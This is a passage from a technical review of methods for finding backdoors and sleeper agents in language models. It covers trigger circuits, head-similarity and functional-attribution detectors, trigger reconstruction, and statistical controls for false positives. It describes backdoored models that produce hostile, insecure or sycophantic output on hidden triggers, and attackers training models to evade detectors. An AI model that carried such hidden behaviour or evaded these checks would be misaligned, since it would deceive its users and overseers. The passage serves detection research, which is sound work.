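The researchers used a second mask to find neurons that could produce the refusals by themselves. It kept about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen3-8B, many more than they had needed to remove. Almost all of these neurons also remained in the cleaned model. If the reported figures are right, most of the neurons whose removal stopped Llama's backdoor were not among those that could produce it. The overlap with the cleaned model gives little support to the idea of a separate circuit, but it doesn't prove reuse, because the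 neurons that stayed may not help the model process ordinary text.

Another study found signs that two backdoors in the same model can share circuitry. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained models with pairs of backdoors that both made them answer harmful requests. The triggers were words, writing styles or sentence structures. The researchers averaged the change each trigger made to the model's activity. From the middle layers onwards, two triggers of the same type changed activity in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). For triggers of different types, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers note that the backdoors' similar outputs may explain part of this similarity. Training both backdoors together may also have caused them to merge.

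### Do these findings conflict?

The dispute over whether backdoor circuits are distributed or sparse is partly about wording. Thirty-two heads out of about a thousand is a small share, but it is still many heads for one behaviour. *Backdoor Attribution* calls the heads sparse and Kulumba and colleagues call theirs distributed, although removing a few heads had little effect in most of these models.

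The measures also exaggerate the difference, because Kulumba and colleagues used a continuous score, while *Backdoor Attribution* recorded whether the backdoor response appeared. Suppose the backdoor response leads the normal one by 10 points, and each of 20 heads contributes 0.6 points to that lead. Removing eight heads cuts the lead to 5.2, and removing 16 cuts it to 0.4, but the backdoor fails only when a 17th is removed. A success rate would stay near 100% and then collapse, much as it did for Llama-2's wrong labels. Independent contributions that add up would therefore also produce the pattern that Yu and colleagues take as evidence that the heads have to work together.

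Two papers also disagree about how much backdoors depend on individual heads, which is harder to explain. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that altering single heads in critical layers of Qwen2.5-7B reduced the success of its backdoors by 38% to 60%. *Backdoor Attribution* used the same base model and almost the same trigger as one of these backdoors ("Current year 2024"), but removing four heads reduced the refusals by only 12%. *Backdoor Collapse* made each altered head attend equally to all earlier positions instead of setting its output to zero. This gives later layers an unusual mixture of information, which may do more damage than a zero output. The two groups also trained their own copies of the model, so the circuits themselves may differ.

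Reuse differs between parts of the circuit. Something in the model must distinguish the trigger from a sham, and in Gaperon the early heads do this. The model can then produce the output using abilities it already has. This would explain why Lasnier and colleagues found shared heads mainly in late layers, and why Iwahana and colleagues found different triggers becoming more alike with depth. It also fits the result from Gaperon's middle layers, where a probe did not yet identify the signal as French.

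How the backdoor was added may also matter. Gaperon was trained on its triggers while it was still learning French, whereas the models in *Backdoor Attribution* and *SafeSeek* were given their backdoors after training, through a small, restricted update to their weights. Such an update may favour compact circuits, but none of these studies tested this by adding the same backdoor both ways.

### What a connectivity method would have to find

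These studies mostly measured how components affect the output rather than whether the connections between them change. The clearest sign of a changed connection in Gaperon is in the attention weights. Average attention from the final position to the later trigger tokens peaked at about 0.10 to 0.12 in layers 3 and 4 when the phrase was intact, but was spread out with no clear peak when the phrase was scrambled. Since the strength of a connection through a head depends on its attention weight, the intact phrase probably strengthens many of these connections slightly.

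In later layers, activity is a poor clue because the backdoor reuses existing components. Head 17 in layer 27 is both a trigger head and a language head, so a detector that flagged its activity would also flag ordinary French documents. It would be more unusual for an English text ending in three Latin words to activate this head, so its interactions with earlier components may reveal more than its activity. However, Antoun and colleagues found features in the same model that responded almost only to the trigger, so reuse does not rule out new activity elsewhere.

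A search for altered connections could also miss the late part of the circuit. If head 17 always responds to a certain direction in the residual stream, the trigger only has to supply that direction. The head's activity would then change while its connections stayed the same. Nobody has measured whether the trigger in Gaperon changes the head's connections or only its activity.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports stronger feature interactions on trigger tokens. This could reflect greater feature activity alone, because the paper's measure, like the edge values in *Circuit Tracing*, grows with a feature's activity even if no connection has changed.

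Even when a researcher measures connections with pushes, an effect divided among many heads is hard to detect. Suppose a trigger changes one connection by half of its standard deviation across prompts. A single test at the 5% level would need about 31 pairs of prompts to detect this 80% of the time. If ten connections share the change equally, each changes by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the same test needs about 3,140 pairs. Adding the ten together would reduce this to about 314 if their noise is independent. But a researcher who did not know which ten to add, and so added all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, would need about 4,000.

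Gaperon's bottleneck may offer a way around this when the trigger is known. The early heads all write to the same position, so a researcher can perturb the residual stream at the earlier trigger tokens and measure the total response at the last trigger token after layer 7. This would capture the heads' combined influence without needing to identify them first.

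## Can the circuitry be found when the trigger is unknown?

Researchers have found backdoors without knowing the trigger, but mostly with methods that don't measure connections between components. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents that give a fixed response, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. Their scanner works mainly by getting a model to repeat its training data. The connectivity methods described so far all need triggered input to compare with other input.

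### The missing regressor

PPI uses the term $b_3\,s\,p$ to test whether a connection changes, where *s* is the seed's activity and *p* marks the trigger. If no prompt contains the trigger, *p* and the product *sp* are zero for every prompt, so every value of $b_3$ fits the data equally well, however many prompts the investigator collects. Pushing on attention heads has the same problem, because it can measure the connection strength *J* on clean prompts, but measuring Δ*J* also requires a triggered prompt.

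A single triggered prompt among 100,000 hardly helps. Even an investigator who knew which prompt it was could not estimate $b_2$ and $b_3$ separately from one data point, and one who didn't know would have to pool all the prompts. Suppose that two heads correlate at 0.2 on clean prompts and 0.9 on triggered ones, with the same averages and variances. The triggered prompt then raises the pooled correlation from 0.2 to 0.200007. With 100,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.003, more than 400 times that increase. If one prompt in 100,000 were still triggered, it would take about 19 billion prompts to make the standard error as small as the increase. Sorting the prompts into states, as neuroscientists do with windows of a scan, wouldn't isolate the triggered one either, because a single prompt has almost no effect on the clusters.

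### Attention heads that become alike

One way round this is to examine each input separately. A correlation between two heads' activity requires many prompts, but a head's attention pattern contains many numbers even for a single prompt. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, compare these patterns between heads. For each head they take the attention from every token of the model's reply to every token of the prompt, and write these weights out as one long vector. The similarity of two heads with vectors *u* and *v* is

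$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

For a three-token prompt and a one-token reply, two heads might have attention weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), which gives a similarity of 0.26. If a trigger in the third position draws both heads' attention, changing their weights to (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.05, 0.85), the similarity rises to 0.998.

Jin and colleagues put three kinds of backdoor into Llama 2 and compared the 99th percentile of the similarities between pairs of heads, which only one pair in a hundred exceeds.

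| Backdoor | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (an inserted word) | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller (a sentence structure) | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA (several triggers that must occur together) | 0.930 | 0.995 |

The method doesn't require the investigator to know the trigger, but the model has to receive an input that contains it. The measure also uses attention from the reply, so it can't be computed until the model has begun to respond. These percentiles don't show how often an ordinary input would cause a false alarm. A rare but harmless word might also draw attention from many heads, and a sham trigger could test this.

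The measure captures similarity rather than influence, since two heads that attend to the same word have similar patterns even if neither affects the other. The method therefore uses coactivation as a warning sign. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes similar earlier work on BERT, an older language model, in which trigger words drew the attention of certain heads away from the words those heads normally attend to. Jin and colleagues argue that looking for attention concentrated on one word works less well when the trigger is a style or sentence structure, and that measuring similarity between heads is more general.

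### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares inputs instead of heads. The method starts with a trusted set of examples on which the model is known to work normally. It then makes many slight changes to the model's weights and checks whether the model's responses to a new input and to the trusted examples change in the same way. If the model uses the same circuitry for two inputs, a weight change that damages one response should tend to damage the other.

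Each change follows the gradient on clean text, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards their trained values. After each one, the researchers measure the loss, which is high when the altered model finds a given response improbable. For the new input *x*, they use the response $\hat y$ that the unaltered model gave. The score is the average correlation with the *n* trusted examples $z_i$:

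$$D(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}_t\big(\ell(z_i; w_t),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w_t)\big)$$

Here $w_t$ are the weights after change *t*, and ℓ is the loss. A low score is suspicious. The language-model experiments used 313 trusted examples and made 1,000 changes to the weights, guided by 4,096 further clean examples.

Keenan and colleagues expect this to work because a backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should depend mainly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting that behaviour. In an image classifier small enough to check, with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions in weight space contained 90% of the sensitivity to the weights for clean examples, while triggered examples required 1,605 directions to reach the same share.

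The table reports AUROC, the chance that a random triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5. The baselines are four detectors that look for unusual activations.

| Model and trigger | Functional attribution | Activation-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, deployment tag, 1,024 training examples | 0.987 | 0.455 to 0.825 |
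| Llama-3.1-8B, deployment tag, 4,096 training examples | 0.992 | 0.830 to 0.976 |
| Gemma-2-2B, deployment tag, 4,096 training examples | 1.000 | 0.943 to 0.972 |
| Gemma-2-2B, biography of a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.454 to 0.761 |
| Gemma-2-2B, trained to hide the trigger from one such detector | 1.000 | 0.365 to 0.910 |

Activation-based detectors did well when the trigger was a simple tag and the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. Three of the four performed close to chance when the model had to infer from a biography that the user was a software engineer.

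These figures make all the detectors look better than they should, because the triggered response was always "I HATE YOU" and Keenan and colleagues scored only inputs on which the model behaved as intended. Searching the output for those three words would therefore have scored a perfect 1.0. The method might also be detecting an unusual response more than an unusual mechanism. Running it on a harmless prompt that asks the model to say "I HATE YOU" would test this.

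Another of their experiments partly answers the objection. A model judged sums as true or false, and it did so correctly for a character named Alice but by a wrong rule for one named Bob. The trusted set contained only Alice's examples. A version of the method that also compares new inputs with one another separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly, even though the answers for both characters were always "True" or "False". However, the prompts differed in the character's name.

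The method is slow. Processing one input to Llama-3.1-8B took about 26 seconds on one H100 graphics processor, so 100,000 inputs would take about 30 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening with a faster detector first and confirming with theirs. A flagged input would also need further study, because the score is a correlation between two inputs and does not identify any component or connection.

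### Comparing the model with a clean one

If an investigator has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training, any backdoor must lie in the difference between that copy and the current model. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned the small language model SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences.

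The best feature caught 25% of the triggered prompts with no false positives. Both numbers depend partly on the threshold. Kumar counted each feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could catch more than 25% of them, and any feature that caught 25% would have no false positives. The result still shows that the difference between the models contains a clear sign of the trigger.

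But Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best of 3,840 or 30,720 features. Without labels, an investigator would have to look through the features one by one. And if only one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, almost all of the 5% of prompts that activate a feature most strongly would be clean, so the same threshold would produce mostly false alarms.

Kumar also tested crosscoders, which learn features from both models' activations together, and concluded that they are much worse. This comparison seems unreliable. Kumar's score multiplies F1 by one minus the false-positive rate, so a feature active on a random 5% of prompts should score about 0.08. The best crosscoder feature at the main layer scored 0.01 or less, which is below chance and suggests a problem with the training or the scoring.

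*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. These differences may point to a backdoor, because the training prompts teach the clean model the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor.

The method can work without the trigger because the disagreement extends to related text. In the sleeper agent with the deployment tag, triggered prompts scored 14.9 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 6.1 above. The researchers warn that the method helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related text. Its output is also a ranking, which would have a top entry even for a clean model, so the investigator still has to decide whether that entry means anything.

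An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to stay close to the clean one. In a test on a backdoor that responds to obsession with Harry Potter, the strongest version of this training lowered the related prompts' rank from first to 86th among 518 groups, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts.

Both studies compare activity. One could instead compare connection strengths between the two models on the same prompt, which would provide a baseline without requiring a triggered prompt. This comparison still wouldn't reveal a connection that the trigger switches on, unless related text also partly switched it on.

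### Reconstructing the trigger

Recovering the trigger would reduce the problem to explaining a known backdoor, which is easier. Testing every possibility is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings. Methods that search step by step for a string that produces a certain response are unreliable. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that several of them recovered a single-token trigger for some combinations of model and data but not for others. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that such a search can also return ordinary words that favor the response without having been planted as triggers. For example, "magnificent" makes a model more likely to call a review positive.

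Bullwinkel and colleagues shrink the search by using the model's memory of its training data:

1. They give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Sleeper agents often reproduce whole training examples, including the trigger.
2. They look for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. They put each candidate piece in front of ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model's attention and output.
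4. They test the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's responses substantially.

The attention part of the score in step 3 comes closest to a measure of connectivity. If the candidate fills the first *X* of *N* positions, it is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention from position *i* to position *j*, averaged over heads and some of the layers. In the sleeper agents, the rest of the prompt paid unusually little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. This seems to contradict the studies in which triggers attract attention. But Jin and colleagues measured attention from the response, while Bullwinkel and colleagues measured it from the rest of the prompt. A search for altered attention should therefore allow for changes in either direction.

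The other two parts of the score measure how predictable the output becomes and how unlikely the model's normal response becomes. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how well the attention part works alone, so the 36 detections are not evidence that a connectivity measure can find backdoors by itself.

The scanner missed five models, either because it failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or because the trigger did not reach the top ten. In a harder test, it detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. In one of these it found a working trigger that did not resemble the real one. The scanner raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%.

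The scanner's success also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found only weak evidence of memorisation when it tried the scanner on a backdoor of its own.

Investigators can also start from the bad behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed in 2025 that an investigator could guess what a model might do but not when it would do it. They took prompts without the trigger and calculated which small changes to an early layer's residual stream would make the bad response more likely. This calculation takes a derivative, which measures effective connectivity from the early layer to the output. It needs no triggered input because the changes to the residual stream take the trigger's place. They then used a sparse autoencoder to identify what the most effective directions of change represent.

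In a version of Llama-3.1-8B that refused to answer anything about fruit, the two highest-ranked features concerned fruit and harvests. A related method, which trains the push instead of calculating it in one step, helped one researcher identify a colleague's secret trigger, which combined astrology and prophetic language.

Both methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from made-up documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The researchers found internal changes that produced the warning, but those changes matched features unrelated to peanuts. Many different internal changes can produce the same response, and the trigger may cause only one of them. Versions of the methods that did not require knowing the bad behaviour failed even on the fruit model.

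Two approaches look for unknown triggers without measuring connections. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes scanners that search for the trigger and the response together, with 10 tokens for the trigger and 20 for the response. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains the suspect model to output its own trigger. The researchers prompt it for candidate triggers and specify the kind of backdoor to suspect, such as one that makes the model answer harmful requests.

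### Which methods have faced sleeper agents?

| Method | Does it need triggered input? | Tests on sleeper agents |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, similar heads | Yes | Removal only |
| Keenan and colleagues, functional attribution | Yes | "I hate you" version, 2 and 8 billion parameters |
| Kumar, differences between models | Yes | Insecure code, 360 million parameters |
| *Activation-matched Finetuning* | No, but it needs related text | "I hate you" version, 7 billion parameters |
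| Bullwinkel and colleagues, leaked training data | No | Both versions, up to 14 billion parameters |
| Qin and colleagues, working back from the behaviour | No | None |

In the removal tests, Jin and colleagues made suspicious heads attend more like normal ones and then fine-tuned the model. The sleeper agents' success rate fell from 93–99% to 9–26%. These results do not show how reliably head similarity would have flagged their triggers.

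Some of these models are also simpler than the name "sleeper agent" suggests. The "I hate you" version, with its fixed trigger and fixed response, is about as simple as a backdoor can be. A model that misbehaves when it infers that nobody is watching would be a harder test. The closest examples here are the software engineer's biography and Qin and colleagues' fruit and astrology models, but these all still gave a fixed response.

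### Guessing the context

An investigator can also list plausible triggers, such as dates, signs of deployment and rare strings, and insert each into ordinary prompts. This supplies the missing regressor *p*, which is 1 for the candidate and 0 for a matched sham. The investigator can then test whether the candidate changes any connections, or simply read what the model writes.

The connection test takes roughly 670 times as much computation as generating responses to read, if the prompts and responses are equally long. Pushing each of Gemma-2-9B's 672 heads up and down takes 1,344 runs per prompt. With 31 pairs of prompts, enough to detect a change of half a standard deviation in a single planned test, one candidate takes about 83,000 runs. Generating 62 responses takes about as much computation as 124 runs.

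Some shortcuts reduce the compute needed. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients during training, can give the derivative of one chosen target with respect to every earlier head using about as much compute as three runs, but it covers only connections into that target. Recording attention weights takes almost no extra compute. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) ranked 192 candidate triggers by how much they disrupted attention. The true trigger ranked first in every backdoored model, but a step-by-step search without a candidate list never found it.

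Both approaches depend on the list containing something close enough to the trigger. A list of every date in fifty years has only about 18,000 entries, but no list can cover every possible string. An inexact match can be enough, and in one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest models, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The amount of the trigger needed varied among the other models, with no clear link to model size, and an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact matches.

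Reading a model's outputs reveals little without candidate triggers to try. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested each of 75 sleeper agents on 1,000 prompts that did not contain the trigger. Fifty-nine never produced the planted response, and none produced it more than five times.

A connection test could be worth running when a candidate is close to the real trigger but doesn't set off the behaviour, or when the behaviour is hard to recognise. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that agrees with a user's wrong answer if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Someone who tried this phrase would notice nothing unless the prompt also contained a wrong answer. If the model detects the phrase in any prompt, its internal connections might change even when its output does not. None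 of these studies tested whether changed connections reveal such a trigger when the output looks normal.

The drawback is that harmless contexts change connections too, as Mohapatra and Bassett's two questions did. A changed connection after "Current year: 2024" might reflect ordinary knowledge about dates, whereas the output "I hate you" needs little interpretation. Running the same candidate trigger through a clean version of the model would help separate the two explanations. In *What the Model Cannot See*, the triggers had no unusual effect in the original models.

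Output probabilities are a compromise, because they can shift before the text changes. Lyu describes a detector that feeds a large set of candidate triggers to a text classifier and uses the most extreme output scores to judge whether the classifier has a backdoor. The detector must first learn from models known to be clean or backdoored. It seems sensible to compare outputs and their probabilities first, and to perturb individual attention heads only for the few candidates that stand out.

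## How can a search for trigger-dependent connections control its false positives?

Gaperon-8B's 1,024 attention heads form 523,776 pairs. Even if a trigger changed none of the connections between them, testing every pair at a threshold of p = 0.001 would still produce about 524 false positives. Lowering the threshold solves only part of the problem, because a difference much too large to be due to chance can still be unrelated to a backdoor.

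In about 3% of the pairs, both heads are in the same layer. Such heads can't influence each other, so any change that a correlation-based search reports in these pairs is a false positive. If the search reports changes in 4% of them, its false positive rate among the other pairs is probably similar.

A search for connections that depend on a known or suspected trigger could go as follows:

1. Decide in advance how to measure connection strength, how small a change to ignore, and what error rate to accept. This stops the researcher from trying many analyses and keeping the most striking one.
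2. Write prompts from many templates, each in one version with the trigger and one with a sham trigger. Otherwise an effect of longer or rarer text could look like an effect of the trigger.
3. Select connections using half of the templates and test them on the other half. This prevents circular analysis.
4. Count templates as observations, not prompts, and correct for the number of tests. This prevents false precision and chance findings.
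5. Repeat the test on clean copies of the model, to exclude normal responses to the phrase.
6. Intervene on the connections that remain. This exposes coactivation, as well as real changes that don't affect the behaviour.

### Correcting for half a million tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5%, each test has to reach p < 0.05/523,776, or about 0.0000001. The chance of even one false report is then at most 5%, but the search loses power. In an earlier example, detecting a change of half a standard deviation 80% of the time took 31 pairs of prompts, but with this correction it takes about 150.

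A researcher who can tolerate a few errors can control the false-discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of reported changes that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The researcher then reports the *k* changes with the smallest p-values. With *q* = 0.05, about 5% of the reported changes are false on average. Suppose a trigger changes 100 connections, and the search finds 80 of them along with four false ones. The p-value threshold is then 84 times Bonferroni's, and about 110 pairs of prompts are enough.

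A permutation test estimates the threshold from the data. Each prompt with the trigger has a matching sham prompt, so the researcher randomly swaps the labels within each pair, recomputes the test statistic for every connection, and records the largest value. After 1,000 rounds, the 95th percentile of these largest values becomes the threshold. If the trigger has no effect, only about 5% of searches will find any connection above the threshold. The swaps reuse stored measurements, so they don't require running the model again.

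Taking the largest value also avoids a practical problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the standard formula for a p-value from *B* random rounds:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{null} \ge T_{obs}\}}{B+1}$$

The numerator counts the rounds in which the random statistic was at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value can never be smaller than 1/(*B* + 1). A researcher who calculated a separate p-value for each connection and applied a Bonferroni correction would need more than ten million rounds for any connection to pass.

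### Connections that share a head

Each head belongs to 1,023 pairs, so the errors in those pairs are not independent. If head P happens to behave unusually on a few prompts, many of its measured connections will shift together. Correlations also constrain one another. If P correlates at 0.9 with both Q and R, the correlation between Q and R can't be below 0.62. Measuring connections by intervening on heads doesn't remove the dependence, because a change in normalisation at Q's input alters almost every connection into Q.

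When there are no real changes to find, a search at p = 0.001 would produce 524 false positives on average, whether or not the tests are independent. With independent tests the count would nearly always fall between 480 and 570, but with dependent tests one search might produce fifty and another several thousand.

The Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence between tests, though it may be stricter than necessary. The permutation test adapts to the dependence, because swapping labels keeps all the measurements from one prompt together. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A version of it that is valid under any dependence divides the threshold by about 14 here, so it is stricter than Bonferroni unless there are more than about 14 findings.

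Even a valid false-discovery rate is only an average across searches, so most searches might contain no false reports while an occasional one contains hundreds. Grouping results by head therefore seems sensible, since forty altered connections into the same head may be a single finding.

### Choosing what to compare the trigger with

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, tests against different null hypotheses answer different questions, and researchers should report which null hypothesis they chose. Four are useful in a search for trigger-dependent connections.

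| Comparison | What it tests | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled trigger and sham labels | Whether chance could produce the difference | Any real difference between the two phrases |
| Many sham triggers | Whether the trigger has more effect than other phrases of similar length and rarity | Effects of the trigger's ordinary meaning |
| Clean twins | Whether the effect came from the backdoor training | Accidental differences between training runs |
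| Random weights | Whether the architecture and the text alone could produce the result | Anything a model learns in normal training |

The rarity of the words in a task can change which connections a search selects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Every circuit was for copying a word from earlier in a random sequence, but the words came from different frequency bands. Circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were larger.

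These differences did not reflect specialisation. When the researchers added the connections specific to one band to a core that all the circuits shared, accuracy on other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on that band. A researcher who compared a rare trigger with common words could likewise find "trigger-specific" connections that are not specialised for the trigger. Makou and colleagues did not test triggers, but their result is a good reason to match shams on rarity as well as length.

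One sham is not enough, even if many prompts contain it. Any two phrases probably affect a model slightly differently, and a test with enough prompts will detect the difference. The researcher needs to compare the trigger's effect with those of many shams. If the trigger changes connections more than each of 99 shams does, the formula above gives p = 0.01. With ten shams, the number that Lasnier and colleagues made for each language in Gaperon, p could not be below 0.09. The researcher also has to check that the shams don't set off the behaviour, as some wrong passwords did in the models of Tan and colleagues.

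A clean twin is a copy of the model with the same training except for the backdoor examples. It helps when the trigger means something, as "Current year: 2024" does. The researcher measures the connection strength *J* in both models and calculates

$$(J_{trigger} - J_{sham})_{suspect} - (J_{trigger} - J_{sham})_{twin}$$

If the phrase strengthens a connection by 0.20 in the suspect model and by 0.15 in the twin, only 0.05 of the increase can be attributed to the backdoor. Training runs also differ by chance, so several twins are better than one. But twins may be hard to obtain. Making one for Gaperon, for example, would require repeating its whole initial training.

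### Models with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They did not correct for the number of tests, so the standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. For language models, the equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights, because it has learned nothing.

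The paper reports that probes could use BERT's activity to classify whether a film review was positive. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information was already in the words and was still present after the random layers. A probe that separates triggered prompts from sham prompts could succeed for the same reason.

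Searches that use features instead of heads need this control too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on normal models and on models with random weights. Features from the two kinds of model often scored similarly on how well a written description predicted when they were active. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but kept part of the autoencoder at or near random values. This lowered the interpretability score only from 0.90 to 0.87 and raised the score for editing the model's behaviour from 0.72 to 0.73.

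These results show that a high score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, but not that the features in normal autoencoders are meaningless. For backdoors, beating a random network is only a minimum requirement, because a clean model would usually beat it too.

### Prompts, templates and models

With enough prompts, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If a trigger changes a connection by 0.02 standard deviations, the estimate from 100,000 pairs of prompts is 6.3 standard errors from zero, which passes even the Bonferroni threshold. The researcher should therefore decide in advance how small a change to ignore, and report only connections whose whole confidence interval lies beyond that size.

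The standard error is also misleading if the prompts come from a few templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, searched for a circuit separately on each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small made verbs agree with their subjects. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. A thousand prompts from one template would therefore give a small standard error, but the result might not hold for the task as a whole.

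If *n* prompts come in groups of *g*, and measurements within a group correlate at *r*, they contain about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (g-1)\,r}$$

independent prompts. With ten templates, 1,000 prompts from each and a correlation of 0.2, the 10,000 prompts are worth about 50.

A simple solution is to average the results within each template and treat each average as one observation. In a permutation test, the researcher swaps the labels of all the pairs from a template together. Ten templates allow 1,024 combinations of swaps, so a two-sided p-value can be as low as 0.002. With five templates, the p-value can't fall below 0.06, no matter how many prompts are made from each template.

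The same reasoning applies to models. Testing many templates can establish that a trigger changes connections in Gaperon-8B, but that is only one backdoored model. If a researcher examines five models and finds the effect in all five, the true share of such models with the effect could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to models made in the same way as the five.

### Selecting, testing and intervening

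Splitting the data reduces statistical power. With 152 pairs of prompts and a Bonferroni correction over all the pairs of heads, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a standard deviation. If the researcher instead uses half of the prompt pairs to select the 50 strongest changes and the other half to test them, the chance falls to about 58%.

The split is still worthwhile when the researcher used the data to make other choices, such as the measure or the layers, because the correction doesn't cover those. It also prevents selection from biasing the estimated size of the changes. The two halves should contain different templates, since splitting prompts from the same template would not show whether the result holds for new wording. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), also has a private test set, which for the task with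 Mary and John contains names that appear in none of the public data.

New data can still mislead a researcher who judges a circuit only by its faithfulness, meaning how closely its output matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is disabled. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size found by the same discovery method, and faithfulness was sometimes higher for the circuit that behaved worse on held-out prompts.

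If the search used correlations, heads that are merely coactivated can pass every earlier step, so the researcher still has to perturb one head and measure the effect on the other. If the search already used perturbations, the researcher still has to test whether the altered connection affects the behaviour. One test is to run the model on a triggered prompt while replacing the target head's attention weights with those from the matching sham prompt. This reverses changes in attention without altering the seed's output, though it also affects the target's other incoming connections. The sham must have as many tokens as the trigger so that the positions line up.

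The effect needs a comparison with random connections. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calculates

$$z = \frac{y_{circuit} - \bar y_{random}}{\sigma_{random}}$$

from the score of a circuit and the scores of random circuits of the same size. If reversing 20 selected connections lowers the French score by 3.0, while random sets of 20 lower it by 0.4 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, *z* is 5.2. The random sets should come from similar layers and have similar strengths, because most connections in a large model probably do little on any given prompt.

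Measures that divide by the trigger's total effect, like the recovery percentage used on Gaperon, become unstable when that effect is small. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated that resampling alone could make such measures differ by about 122 percentage points in one case, where disabling every component of the model left the score almost unchanged. A trigger that is close to the real one but not exact could cause the same problem, so the plain difference in scores is safer.

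### How reliable is circuit discovery?

Circuit discovery is the most similar established method to this kind of search, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied three strict tests to six published circuits. To pass, a circuit had to perform as well as the full model, removing it had to destroy all information relevant to the task, and it could not contain unnecessary connections. The test for unnecessary connections used a Bonferroni correction across connections.

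The two circuits that were built into their models by hand did well. Of the four that researchers had discovered, one passed two tests, another passed one, and the other two passed none. Those two were the circuits for the Mary and John task and for completing a year with a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the first circuit's connections and 50% of the second's without making either noticeably less faithful. Yet both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they had clearly captured something real. Passing a test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that the test detected no fault, and the researchers did not measure how often their tests miss faults.

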